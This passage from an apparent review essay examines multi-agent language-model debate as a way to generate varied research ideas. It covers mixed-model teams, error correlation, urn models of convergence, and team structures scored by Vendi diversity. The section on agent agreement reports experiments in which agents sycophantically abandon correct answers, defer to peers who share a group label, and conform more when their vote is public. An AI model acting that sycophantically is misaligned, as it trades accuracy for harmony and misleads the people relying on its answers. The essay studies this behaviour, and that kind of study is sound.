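A persona changes what a model is likely to write, but all the personas still draw on one set of parameters. Agents on different models could bring different knowledge and make different mistakes. The best-known case for mixing models is *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), since retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*. Zhang, Cui and colleagues found that five debate methods seldom beat a single agent that reasoned step by step, and they proposed using different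 models as the remedy. In their version, every call goes at random to GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B, so an agent may switch models between rounds.

They tested four of the methods on nine sets of questions about general knowledge, maths and programming. Mixed debates scored between 2.7% and 8.2% higher than the average of the two single-model debates, but that average was easy to beat because one model was weaker than the other. Compared with debates using only GPT-4o-mini, mixed debates scored 2.4, 2.3 and 0.3 percentage points higher with three of the methods and 1.7 points lower with the fourth. The best mixed debate averaged 76.7%, slightly below the 77.0% that GPT-4o-mini averaged when working alone, step by step.

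The improvement came mainly from questions that only one of the two models could answer. When neither could, the mixed team usually failed as well. What a second model adds therefore depends on how often the two fail together. If each model is wrong on a share $e$ of questions and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e^2 + \rho\, e(1-e)$$

If two models are each wrong 30% of the time, both are wrong together 9% of the time when their errors are unrelated, about 20% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 30% when they always fail together, in which case the second model adds nothing.

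Sceptics argue that real models are closer to the bad end of this scale because they learn from much the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. This happened more often when the models shared a developer or architecture, but also when they were more accurate. A team of the best available models may therefore be less varied than expected, even if they come from different developers.

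*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, and offered shared training data as one explanation. These correlations overstate how similarly the models reason, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. A surprising event makes all well-informed forecasters wrong in the same direction, even if they reason differently.

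Designers can respond by choosing models based on how they differ. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) describes a procedure that tests candidates in advance and favours teams whose members are accurate, rarely fail on the same questions and make different predictions. These teams beat teams chosen for accuracy alone. But research ideas have no answer key, so designers who want them can't calculate how often models fail together on that task.

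Shared errors are only indirect evidence about ideas, since two models can choose the same wrong option in an exam and still design different studies. The more direct evidence is mixed. *IDEAFix* (2026), a test of prompts meant to push models away from obvious solutions, found that ideas from different providers' models stayed similar and leaned strongly towards digital technology. Jiang and colleagues also reported similarity across models.

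Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that mixing models in actual group discussions made the proposals more diverse. They ran three agents on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all with the persona of a first-year doctoral student, and collected 50 final proposals on each of 20 topics. The average Vendi score was 3.40, compared with 2.76 for teams running only on DeepSeek-V3 and 2.87 for teams running only on GPT-5.1. The mixed teams beat the DeepSeek teams on 19 of the 20 topics. Every mixed team used the same three models, so the greater diversity across runs did not come from giving different runs different models.

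A smaller trial by Chen and colleagues seems to contradict this, as the same kind of mixed team scored 2.64, 4% below the DeepSeek teams. But the comparison was biased against mixing, because smaller sets get lower Vendi scores and the mixed teams had only 25 proposals per topic on five topics, while the DeepSeek teams had 50 per topic on twenty. Even so, teams of experts from different fields scored 2.94 on mixed models and 2.20 on DeepSeek alone, so giving the agents different expertise had not produced a wide range of proposals when they all ran on one model.

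This is the best evidence that different models add something that personas don't, but two controls are missing. Chen and colleagues did not report results for teams running only on GPT-4o or only on Claude Sonnet 4, either of which might have matched the mixed team. They also did not pool proposals that the three models had written separately. Terwiesch and colleagues widened the range of product ideas by pooling output from different vendors' models without any discussion, so the debate may have contributed nothing to the mixed teams' gain.

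## Why agents come to agree with one another

In the street-tree debate, agent C first proposed a study of who waters the trees but ended up proposing a soil survey much like A's and B's. C may have switched because A's argument was good, because C's training favours agreeable replies, because two agents outnumbered it, or because it copied text about soil that was in its context. It is rarely possible to tell which from a transcript, because in every case C would write a revised plan and give plausible reasons for it.

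An experimenter can tell the causes apart by changing one thing at a time. If C is persuaded by good arguments, it should keep its plan when A states only a conclusion or backs it with empty reasoning. Sycophancy means agreeing with another party for the sake of agreement, against the evidence or the agent's task. A sycophantic C would respond to who is speaking or who will see its answer, even if the arguments stay the same. Conformity means moving towards the view most other agents hold, whatever the reason, so it can overlap with both. To isolate the effect of how many agents agree, the experimenter can present the same argument from one agent and then from three. Copying can happen without a social cause, because text in an agent's context can make similar text more probable. If C moves towards a soil plan even when the prompt says the user has rejected the soil plans, copying is the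 likely explanation.

C might also have changed its plan without reading anything, so each of these tests needs a control group of agents that revise alone.

### Changes that need no argument

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this control in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five instances of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again under three conditions, always starting from its original answer: seeing nothing from the other agents, seeing only their answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

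Agents changed 37% of their answers even when they saw nothing from the other agents. The wording of the request accounts for part of this. In a separate check, agents changed 8.8% of their answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

Of the agents that kept their answer when alone, 29.3% switched to another agent's answer after seeing other agents' answers without the reasoning, so arguments can't explain these switches. Of the 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Another 487 agents switched only when they saw the reasoning. Of these, 146 switched to the right answer and 166 switched from the right answer to a wrong one, so the reasoning influenced agents without reliably improving their answers.

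Hao and colleagues then had a single peer give a wrong answer and varied the accompanying text. They used 500 cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the rates are higher than an ordinary debate would produce. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model adopted the wrong answer.

| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
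| Answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| Answer and general text that solves nothing | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| Answer and plausible wrong reasoning | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

Empty text made GPT-4o more likely to give in and DeepSeek less likely. Plausible reasoning about the specific question persuaded all three models most effectively, although those messages were also longer. The models respond to an argument's content, but a bad argument can also persuade them.

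Agents were also more likely to adopt an answer that appeared more often. In another test, GPT-4o agents saw four answers and then answered correctly 5.6% of the time if none was right, 14.0% if one was, 61.2% if two were and 89.2% if three were. A single right answer already makes the solution available, so most of the later improvement came from how many answers supported it. Following a majority can be sensible if its members reached their views separately, but it is less so among copies of one model, which tend to make the same mistakes.

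### Separating peer content from the prompt

A debate prompt is longer than an ordinary one, shows the agent its earlier answer, and asks for a revision. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated the effects of these differences from the effect of the content of the other agents' messages. They ran teams of ten copies of a small model for three rounds, on maths problems with unusually large numbers and on hard exam questions in subjects such as physics and accounting.

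In the debate condition, each agent read the answers and reasoning of the other nine. In the self-correction condition, each agent got the same revision prompt and its own earlier answer, but nothing from the others. A third condition replaced the other agents' answers and reasoning with reasoning about unrelated problems. In the table, agreement is the average share of agents that gave their team's most common answer, and accuracy is the share of questions the team got right by vote. All figures are percentages after the third round.

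| Model and test | Agreement: debate | Agreement: unrelated text | Agreement: alone | Accuracy: debate | Accuracy: unrelated text | Accuracy: alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, maths | 83.5 | 71.4 | 73.0 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1, maths | 67.6 | 40.1 | 46.5 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Ministral 3, maths | 42.3 | 48.7 | 55.2 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5, exam | 90.1 | 80.5 | 81.7 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
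| Llama 3.1, exam | 79.6 | 62.1 | 64.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |
| Ministral 3, exam | 83.5 | 81.2 | 84.1 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |

For Qwen and Llama, debate raised agreement well above both controls, so the content of the messages must have caused the increase, rather than a longer prompt or a request to revise. Debate never beat self-correction on accuracy, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. On maths, Ministral agents that held a right answer abandoned it 70% of the time in debate, but they scattered across different answers instead of converging.

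The unrelated text also partly tests whether agents copy answers they see. Qwen agents gave the most common answer in that text only 1.3% of the time on maths, and about a quarter of the time on exam questions with four options, as expected by chance. So they don't copy just any answer they see, though they might still copy one that fits the question.

Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of the agreement to sycophancy and report that up to 85.5% of agents adopted the majority's answer. That figure seems to include agents that held the answer from the start, as their tables for mixed teams explicitly do. Agreement on the same test was 81.7% even when agents had no contact, so the share that switched to the majority's answer must be far below 85.5%. The experiment also didn't vary the social setting, so it can't separate sycophancy from the influence of being outnumbered.

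Starting from more varied answers made little difference to final agreement. Raising Qwen's temperature lowered initial agreement on maths from 58.4% to 49.5%, but agreement after the debate was 82.5%, compared with 83.5% at the lower temperature. In a small trial with a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, the agents agreed almost completely from the start, so they had little to debate. They changed only 2% to 6% of their answers per round, and debate scored 90% on the exam questions, compared with 87% for self-correction.

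### Agreement for the sake of agreement

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's assigned job. A debater's job is to hold an accurate position when others disagree, and a judge's is to assess the answers without simply echoing a confident one.

The main measure, the disagreement collapse rate, covers debates in which the agents disagree and at least one is right. It is the share of these debates that do not end with every agent right. Another measure tracks how often an agent gives up a correct answer during a disagreement. The third is a sycophancy score from 0 to 100. A model judge reads the exchange and rates how far the agent echoed others without reasoning of its own.

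Two copies of Llama 3.3 failed to agree on the right answer in 86% of such debates on common-sense questions, and they scored slightly below a single Llama overall. Across all settings on that test, agents with higher sycophancy scores gave up right answers more often (correlation 0.90). Part of this correlation may come from the method, because an agent that moves to a wrong answer rarely has good reasoning for a judge to find.

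Yao and colleagues therefore also varied temperament directly. They wrote eight sets of instructions, from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees (level 1) to a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony even at the cost of accuracy (level 8), and tried every combination for pairs of debaters. Pairs of Qwen agents scored between 82.0% and 83.9% on the common-sense questions, with two peacemakers scoring lowest. The widest range for any pair was 5.9 percentage points, on a harder exam. The judge's temperament had little effect.

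They recommend mixing peacemakers with troublemakers because many of the best combinations included both. The evidence for this is thin. Two troublemakers did best when Qwen debated Llama on the common-sense questions, and the best of dozens of combinations will look good partly by luck. Instructions to be agreeable do some harm, but these ranges are too small for temperament to explain most failed debates.

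Labels showing which answer is an agent's own can make it more likely to switch to another agent's answer. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) let each agent read one other agent's answer. When the two disagreed on a general-knowledge exam, Qwen2.5-32B agents adopted the other's answer more often than they kept their own, by 61 percentage points. Removing the labels reduced the gap to 2 points. The arguments had not changed, so the labels caused nearly all of the gap. However, debate prompts typically ask an agent to revise its own answer in light of others' advice, so the agent may partly be following instructions rather than simply deferring.

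Models adopt their peers' answer more often when they share a group label with them, even a meaningless one. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed twelve models a wrong answer from seven unanimous peers. The models switched to it 13.3% of the time when nobody had a group label. When the prompt assigned the model to a blue group, the rate was 16.4% if the peers were also blue and 4.2% if they were green. Asking models to reason before answering halved the rate without labels to 6.7% and removed most of the labels' effect.

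All these tests use questions with right answers. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto et al. (2026) instead asked models to vote on whether a room should display a banana or an apple. The prompt gave the model a private preference and said that its colleagues preferred the other fruit. Four of six models followed the colleagues more often when the ballot was public than when it was secret. A fifth did so when the prompt added that the vote would count in a performance review. Making the ballot public gives no information about which fruit is better, so the extra agreement looks like sycophancy. Five models also followed the colleagues more when those colleagues had seen the room, which is a sensible reason to follow them. Each condition had 120 repetitions, but five of the six models ran at a temperature of 0 or 0.1, where repetitions are nearly identical,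 so the results depend on a few prompts.

### Debate as an urn

Agents can also converge without any bias towards others. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) modelled debate between agents that simply count the answers they read. They wanted to explain why a majority vote on agents' first answers did as well as debate. Over seven tests with five Qwen2.5-7B agents, the vote averaged 76.9% and the best form of debate averaged 73.8%.

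This seems to contradict Du and colleagues, who found that debate beat voting. On grade-school maths, Choi and colleagues traced the difference to how a program extracts the final answer from each agent's text. With Du and colleagues' extraction method, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. When every agent had to state its answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%.

The model works like an urn. Take three balls for idea A and one for idea B. Draw a ball at random, put it back and add a copy. With probability 3/4 the ball is an A, and A's share rises to 4/5. With probability 1/4 it is a B, and A's share falls to 3/5. The expected share is

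$$\frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{4}{5} + \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{3}{5} = \frac{15}{20} = \frac{3}{4}$$

so on average nothing changes. The same holds for every later draw. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale.

Individual runs still drift, because drawing one kind of ball makes that kind more likely to be drawn again. Eventually, A makes up more than 90% of the balls in about 27% of runs, while B gains the majority in one run out of eight. The chance that two balls drawn from the same urn differ falls from 37.5% at the start to an average of 30%. But if one ball is drawn from each of many finished urns, three quarters of them are still A. Debate in this model never produces a third idea, C. It narrows the range of ideas within a run but not across runs, as long as the final output is picked at random.

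In the full model, an agent holds a positive number for each possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its number. After reading $n$ answers, it adds one to an answer's number for every time that answer appeared. Let $S$ be the sum of its numbers before reading and $p_{t-1}$ its probability of giving the right answer. If the agents it reads are, on average, as likely to be right as it is, it expects to read $n\,p_{t-1}$ right answers, so

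$$\mathbb{E}[p_t] = \frac{S\,p_{t-1} + n\,p_{t-1}}{S+n} = p_{t-1}$$

The result rests on four assumptions:

- The set of possible answers is fixed.
- Agents respond only to how often an answer appears, and reasons add nothing.
- Every answer has the same weight, whoever gave it and whether or not it is right.
- The agents an agent reads share its average belief. This holds if identical agents all read one another, but can fail if each reads only its neighbours.

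The result follows almost directly from these assumptions, since nothing in the model favours correct answers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) therefore treats it as a result about the symmetric case. Real debates only partly fit this result. The average accuracy of Qwen agents stayed near 80% over five rounds of medical questions, as the model predicts, but fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic.

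Debate can improve accuracy if agents are more likely to move toward right answers than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues used the answer key to make agents keep any right answer they reached, which raised accuracy on formal logic after five rounds from 50% to 68%. Zhu and colleagues show that, without a key, expected belief in the right answer rises if agents give more weight to confident answers and confident answers are more often right. But in the small models that Bertalanič and Fortuna tested, stated confidence barely correlated with correctness (0.02 to 0.17).

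### From exam answers to ideas

The assumption of a fixed set of answers fails when agents work on ideas. When agent A adds nursery of origin to its soil survey, it puts a new kind of ball in the urn. An agent that reads the council's watering records can add another. Choi and colleagues suggest extending the model to open tasks by grouping similar texts and counting the groups, but a plan that combines soil and watering belongs to two groups at once. Their one test of open-ended writing used summaries of 30 news articles, which have reference texts to match, so it provides little evidence about new ideas. The martingale result therefore doesn't rule out that debate can produce something new.

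The losses in accuracy don't carry over directly to debates about ideas either. Switching from a right answer to a popular wrong one is a mistake, but an agent that drops a watering study for a soil survey may be making a good choice. Yao and colleagues' collapse rate also counts lasting disagreement as a failure, which it need not be for ideas. On a multiple-choice exam, an agent either changes its answer or keeps it. When agents debate research plans, one can add parts of another agent's plan to its own, so counting only complete switches would miss much of the convergence among ideas.

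The effects of labels, numbers and plausible text are more likely to carry over to debates about ideas, because they don't depend on a right answer. They may even be stronger there. Soffer and colleagues found less conformity on questions that the models could solve well, and an agent can't calculate which hypothesis to pursue. If it can't check a proposal, it must judge it mostly by how convincing it sounds and how many others support it.

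Exam debates also seldom lead to an answer that nobody had proposed. When Hao and colleagues' GPT-4o agents saw only each other's answers, 295 of 2,436 changes of answer were to one that no other agent had given. When they also saw each other's reasoning, only 38 of about 2,630 were. The rate could be higher for ideas, because a multiple-choice question leaves few unused options.

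## What reading one another's answers does to the range of ideas

Agents that read one another's answers tend to agree, which narrows the range of ideas within a run. The range across runs can still narrow or widen, depending on whether separate debates settle on the same idea.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the range across runs with and without debate. Chen and colleagues compared different kinds of discussion with one another.

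### Debate compared with answers written apart

Nguyen and colleagues used four kinds of open-ended task: proposing a research idea from a single keyword such as "meteorology", writing an argumentative essay, solving a household problem with a few odd objects, and creative writing. In each run, five copies of a small open model answered a prompt and revised their answers for two rounds, and a judge picked a winner. The researchers ran each prompt 15 times, split the winners into three sets of five, and computed the Vendi score of each set. A larger model scored quality out of 100. In a check on 120 pairs of answers, the larger model agreed with the majority of three human raters 81% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another.

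The table shows the results for research ideas. The range can be at most 5.

| Method | Quality, Qwen3-8B | Range, Qwen3-8B | Quality, Gemma 3 12B | Range, Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 66.5 | 2.54 | 75.3 | 2.69 |
| One agent revising alone | 69.7 | 2.59 | 81.8 | 2.72 |
| Five separate answers, judge picks | 67.2 | 2.58 | 76.3 | 2.66 |
| Ordinary debate | 74.0 | 2.47 | 82.5 | 2.44 |
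| Debate with personas | 72.2 | 2.58 | 81.9 | 2.70 |
| Creative-MAD | 71.5 | 3.04 | 82.2 | 3.51 |

Ordinary debate raised quality and slightly lowered the range of ideas across runs. If every pair of winners in a set of five were equally similar, Qwen's drop from 2.54 to 2.47 would mean each pair's cosine similarity rose from about 0.675 to 0.69. Many of the drops are no larger than the scatter between sets of five, so no single drop is strong evidence. But the range was lower under ordinary debate than for single answers in all sixteen combinations of four models and four tasks that Nguyen and colleagues tried.

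The drop in range seems to come from agents reading one another's answers, together with the instructions on what to do with them. The range held up when the judge chose among five answers written separately, so the judge doesn't seem to be responsible. Agents that revised without reading anyone else's work also kept their range, so revision alone doesn't explain the drop. The debate prompt told each agent to combine the best elements of the other ideas and build its new answer directly on that synthesis. A prompt that asked agents to defend their own plans might narrow the range less.

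Longer debates narrow the range of ideas further. With Qwen, going from one round of revision to five raised the quality of research ideas from 69.9 to 78.0 but lowered their range from 2.54 to 2.38. The order of speaking may matter too. When agents spoke in turn, each reading what earlier speakers had just written, the range after two rounds was 2.54, the same as for single answers, and quality was 75.5.

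Nguyen and colleagues also scored the winners from a group of five different models with and without debate, a comparison missing from the mixed-model experiments described earlier. For research ideas, the range without debate was 3.41, well above that of any ordinary single-model group. Debate lowered it to 3.29 but raised quality from 79.2 to 85.6. On household problems, debate lowered the range from 2.89 to 2.63. The wide range of these mixed groups therefore came from the models, and debate reduced it.

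### Must agents disagree within a run for runs to differ?

Nguyen and colleagues offer a proof that ideas can't vary across runs unless they vary within each run. They start from the observation that debate makes the answers in each run more alike, so the judge has to choose from a narrow pool. From this they infer that the winners of separate runs also become more alike. In the limit, every pair of winners has a similarity of 1. The similarity matrix, divided by the number of runs, then has one eigenvalue of 1 and the rest are 0, so the Vendi score across runs falls to 1.

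Even if each run produces a narrow pool of answers, the winners of different runs can differ widely. A run's winner will be close to the other answers in that run, but the pools themselves can be far apart.

Take the earlier example of fifteen street-tree debates in which all agents agree by the end, on soil in five runs, nurseries in five and watering in five. Within each run the plans are identical, so the Vendi score there is 1. Across runs, treating the three kinds of plan as unrelated, the similarity table consists of three blocks of ones, each five rows by five columns. Divided by 15, it has three eigenvalues of 1/3 and twelve of 0, which gives

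$$VS = \exp\left(3 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3}\log 3\right) = 3$$

That is the highest score three kinds of plan can have, even though no run has any range left.

Language-model agents do sometimes behave like this. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) describes a naming game in which agents try to choose the same name as a partner until the whole population shares a convention. When the names were F and J, 24 of 40 populations settled on F and the others on J, an effective number of 1.96 conventions across runs out of a possible 2. When the names were Q and M, all 40 settled on M. The aim in both versions was agreement within each population, but the outcomes varied across populations only when the names were F and J.

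The range of final ideas across runs depends on how the agents reach agreement. As a simplification, suppose each agent's starting idea is a number drawn independently with variance $\sigma^2$, and all $N$ agents in a run end up with the same number. If they adopt the idea of one agent picked at random, the final ideas of separate runs still have variance $\sigma^2$, the same as without debate. If they settle on the average of their starting ideas, the variance falls to $\sigma^2/N$. If they all move to one idea that the model is biased towards, whatever their starting ideas, the variance falls to 0.

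The proof therefore also requires that separate runs drift towards the same ideas. This is plausible for copies of one model, which tend to produce the same ideas, and the sixteen drops in range support it. But in eleven of the sixteen the Vendi score fell by less than 5%, so any common drift was usually weak.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that keeping agents apart during the debate is the only way to control the range of ideas across runs when the prompt stays fixed. If agents within each run can agree while the runs still differ from one another, a designer could instead give each run its own starting material or set of personas and let its agents agree.

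### Keeping agents apart during a debate

Creative-MAD, the method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, changes ordinary debate by giving each of the five agents its own cognitive lens (analytical, emotional, critical, analogical or practical) and repeating that lens in the prompt every round so that its influence doesn't fade as the agent reads the others' answers. The agent with the critical lens, for instance, is instructed to look for hidden contradictions, and the one with the analogical lens to borrow from unrelated fields.

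The other change limits what each agent reads. After every round, a program computes an embedding of each answer and shows each agent only the two answers least similar to its own. In the street-tree debate, an agent whose answer was a soil survey would read about watering before it read about another soil survey. This also cuts the text agents read by about 30%.

With Qwen, Creative-MAD raised the range of research ideas from 2.47 under ordinary debate to 3.04. With Gemma, the range rose from 2.44 to 3.51. The gains were uneven across the other tasks. With Qwen, the range for essays rose from 1.47 to 2.24, but for household problems only from 1.48 to 1.67. In a pilot study, human raters found Creative-MAD's set of five answers more varied than ordinary debate's for 35 of 40 prompts. On quality, they preferred Creative-MAD's answers for nine prompts and ordinary debate's for ten, and rated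 the rest as ties. The model judge's quality score for Qwen's research ideas fell from 74.0 under ordinary debate to 71.5 under Creative-MAD, a drop equal to a third of the improvement ordinary debate had produced.

To test the selection rule, Nguyen and colleagues kept the lenses and changed which two answers each agent read. The range for research ideas was 2.75 with the two most similar answers, 2.88 with two random ones and 3.04 with the two least similar. Even reading the two most similar answers produced a wider range than ordinary debate, so about half of the gain came from the lenses or from reading two answers instead of four.

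Nguyen and colleagues do not report a comparison with agents that had the same lenses but never read one another's work. In experiments by Moon and colleagues, evolved personas greatly widened the range of independent answers, and lenses might do the same. Creative-MAD loses less range than ordinary debate, but its range could still be narrower than that of the same agents working apart.

Some of the measured range also comes from answers that miss the task. One prompt asked how to carry an antique lamp that was too big for a backpack, using socks, a T-shirt and bubble wrap. Creative-MAD returned a meditation on how objects relate to containers, with no way of carrying the lamp. Another answer discussed the nature of haiku without supplying the haiku the user requested. Such answers raise the Vendi score. Nguyen and colleagues describe them as a recurring pattern but don't say how often they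 occur.

### Rank and expertise

Chen and colleagues asked instead which kinds of team produce the widest range of ideas across runs. In their basic set-up, three agents running on DeepSeek-V3 discussed one of 20 AI research topics for four rounds, with access to a literature search, and one of them wrote a proposal in the fifth. They ran 50 separate discussions per topic in each setting, for a total of 1,000 proposals per setting.

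They compared five teams. In the first, first-year doctoral students talked as equals. In the second, a leader assigned work to two collaborators. The third mixed ranks, with a senior expert, a mid-career researcher and a student. In the fourth, three senior researchers talked without set roles. The fifth was interdisciplinary, with an AI researcher, a biologist and a medical researcher. The table gives each team's Vendi score for all topics pooled, its average Vendi score when each topic is scored separately, and a model judge's ratings, out of 10, for 60 of its proposals.

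| Team | Range, topics pooled | Range, within a topic | Overall quality | Novelty | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students as equals | 8.08 | 2.76 | 7.88 | 6.48 | 7.95 |
| Leader and collaborators | 6.93 | 2.29 | 8.03 | 7.08 | 6.43 |
| Mixed ranks | 6.08 | 2.53 | 8.32 | 7.92 | 6.43 |
| Seniors without roles | 5.57 | 3.09 | 7.95 | 6.75 | 7.03 |
| Interdisciplinary experts | 4.65 | 2.20 | 8.50 | 8.02 | 6.42 |

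Chen and colleagues' main conclusion, that junior teams explore widely while authority and expertise make teams converge, is based on the pooled scores. The scores within a topic are closer to what a user would notice, because a user normally asks for several ideas on one topic. On that measure, the senior researchers without roles rank first and the students second. The seniors' score of 3.09 is in some doubt, because one comparison in the same paper implies 1.66. The higher figure is more plausible, because new runs of the same team at two other temperatures scored even higher.

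A control experiment supports this. Chen and colleagues placed senior or junior personas in a flat group, where all three agents talk as peers, and gave them either directive instructions ("focus on X") or exploratory ones ("what aspects interest you?"). The seniors scored 3.09 with directive instructions and 2.95 with exploratory ones, and the juniors scored 2.90 and 2.87. The seniors' small advantage was statistically significant, but the tone of the instructions made no significant difference. Describing agents as senior therefore doesn't narrow the range of ideas.

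Putting one agent in charge seems to narrow the range of ideas. The led team scored 0.6 to 0.8 below the flat senior team at each of the three temperatures. Transcripts suggest how this happens. In one discussion of reinforcement learning, the leader asked one collaborator to work on the balance between exploring and exploiting, and the other on scaling up. Both kept to their assignments, and the final title recombined the leader's themes. Collaborators began with phrases such as "Building on" in about 61% of led sessions, and with open disagreement in fewer than 1%.

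Chen and colleagues suspect sycophancy, but the prompt told agents to follow the leader's assignments, so the collaborators may just have been doing what it said. The leader also wrote the proposal, so one agent controlled both the direction of the discussion and its result. The 50 leaders on each topic were copies of one model with the same instructions.

The interdisciplinary team probably also scored low because it combined AI, biology and medicine in every run, whatever the topic. As a result, "clinical" and "biological" were among the most common words in its titles. Its sample titles on neuroscience were repeatedly about multi-scale models, synaptic plasticity and clinical use, while the students' titles ranged from memory replay in the hippocampus to alternatives to the standard method of training neural networks. The experiment doesn't show whether the team's proposals would vary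 more if its fields changed from run to run.

The same team got the highest rating for novelty, but a judge that reads one proposal at a time can't detect that forty-nine others resemble it. The prompts also favoured this team by instructing its final writer to devise a new method that fused biology and medicine, while instructing the students not to write beyond their level. The ratings for novelty and workability may largely reflect those instructions.

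### More agents

When Chen and colleagues enlarged the group from three agents to seven, the average range of ideas within a topic rose from 3.09 to 3.32, with gains on 17 of the 20 topics. They divided each score by the number of agents, which gave 1.03 for three agents and 0.47 for seven. They interpreted this drop as a sign that new agents mostly overlap with existing ones.

This ratio is misleading. A group of any size writes one proposal per run, so each score describes 50 proposals from 50 runs, and there is no reason to expect it to rise in proportion to the number of agents. If the range had stayed at 3.09, dividing by seven agents would still have lowered the ratio to 0.44. A fairer reading is that adding four agents widened the range by about 7% while more than doubling the number of contributions per round.

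Nguyen and colleagues found a small change in the opposite direction. Going from three agents to seven lowered the range for research ideas from 2.54 to 2.42 and for household problems from 1.50 to 1.46, while quality rose by a point or less on the first task and 1.5 points on the second. The difference between the two papers' results may come from the final step of each method, though neither paper tests this. In the discussions of Chen and colleagues, one agent writes up the whole conversation, so extra agents add material. In the debates of Nguyen and colleagues, every agent merges what it reads into its own answer, and a larger group gives it more of the common ideas to merge.

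Both changes are small and concern copies of one model. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* found that adding identical agents soon stops improving performance on complex tasks, while adding agents with different models, prompts or tools keeps helping.

### Who reads whom, and when

The nominal group technique, in which members write alone before they talk, should protect unusual ideas. Chen and colleagues tested a version in which every agent wrote alone in round 1, all but the leader talked in rounds 2 and 3, and the whole group talked in round 4. Early in the discussion, this procedure produced the widest range of ideas within a run. Chen and colleagues conclude that it consistently leads to more diversity.

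Their results for finished proposals don't support that. With senior personas, the average range within a topic was 3.13 when agents talked in turn from the start and 2.67 when they wrote alone first. Writing alone first scored lower on all 20 topics. With student personas, the scores were 2.24 and 2.20, which is no real difference.

Averaging could explain how a wider start led to a narrower finish. If three agents write separately and the group blends their plans, the result in every run is close to the middle of what the model usually proposes. If they talk in turn, the first speaker's choice can steer the whole discussion, and that choice varies by chance from run to run. In the calculation above, the blended plans have a variance of $\sigma^2/N$, and the discussions that follow the first speaker have a variance of $\sigma^2$. The presence of a leader could also cause the narrowing. Agents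 that write separately can also repeat one another's ideas. *Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity* (2026) attributes this repetition to parallel agents being unable to see which ideas the others have already used.

Interdisciplinary teams running on GPT-5.1 gave a more favourable result. They scored 2.82 in a discussion where every agent saw the full history, compared with 2.53 when agents wrote alone first and 1.66 in the standard discussion. The reason for the large gap between the two kinds of discussion is unclear, because Chen and colleagues describe agents as speaking in turn in both, and the two scored almost the same with DeepSeek.

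A third pattern splits the agents into new random subgroups every round. Each agent sees only what its own subgroups have written, and a leader reads the last few rounds and writes the proposal. According to a model judge, these discussions kept the highest share of critical or novel turns in their second half. But with o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subgroups reduced the range of proposals. The teams' personas also differed between models, so this comparison can't show whether reasoning models in general do worse in subgroups.

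Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, tested how who reads whom affects agents' opinions rather than their ideas. Twenty-five agents with personas such as nurse or accountant discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or elections for ten rounds. A separate model rated each agent's text on a seven-point scale from strongly against to strongly for. The same agents also did the ten rounds alone, seeing only their own earlier text.

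In 98 of 108 runs, groups ended with less varied opinions than the same agents working alone. The solo agents lost 44% of their initial variance on average, almost all of it in the second round, so leaving out this control would have greatly overstated the effect of discussion. Groups lost 86% when every agent read every other agent's answers, 82% when agents formed two blocks with few links between them, and 70% in a "small-world" network, where agents mostly read their neighbours on a ring.

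Each agent in the fully connected network read texts from 24 others, while agents in the other networks read texts from six or seven on average, so the difference could come from either the number of texts or the shape of the network. The block and small-world networks had similar numbers of links, and the difference between them was not quite statistically significant.

Fadel and colleagues also tried three changes to the prompts and procedure, including one that grouped arguments by side and reminded agents that the number of arguments is not a reason. All three preserved some variance, but mostly the agents just took about one round longer to lose half of it. Creative-MAD's main results come after two rounds of revision, which is too soon to tell whether it prevents convergence or only postpones it.

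### Does the range within a run grow or shrink?

Chen and colleagues report that the range of ideas within a run grows from round to round. Nguyen and colleagues report that it shrinks in ordinary debate and shrinks more slowly in Creative-MAD. Both studies rely on embeddings, but their agents write different kinds of text.

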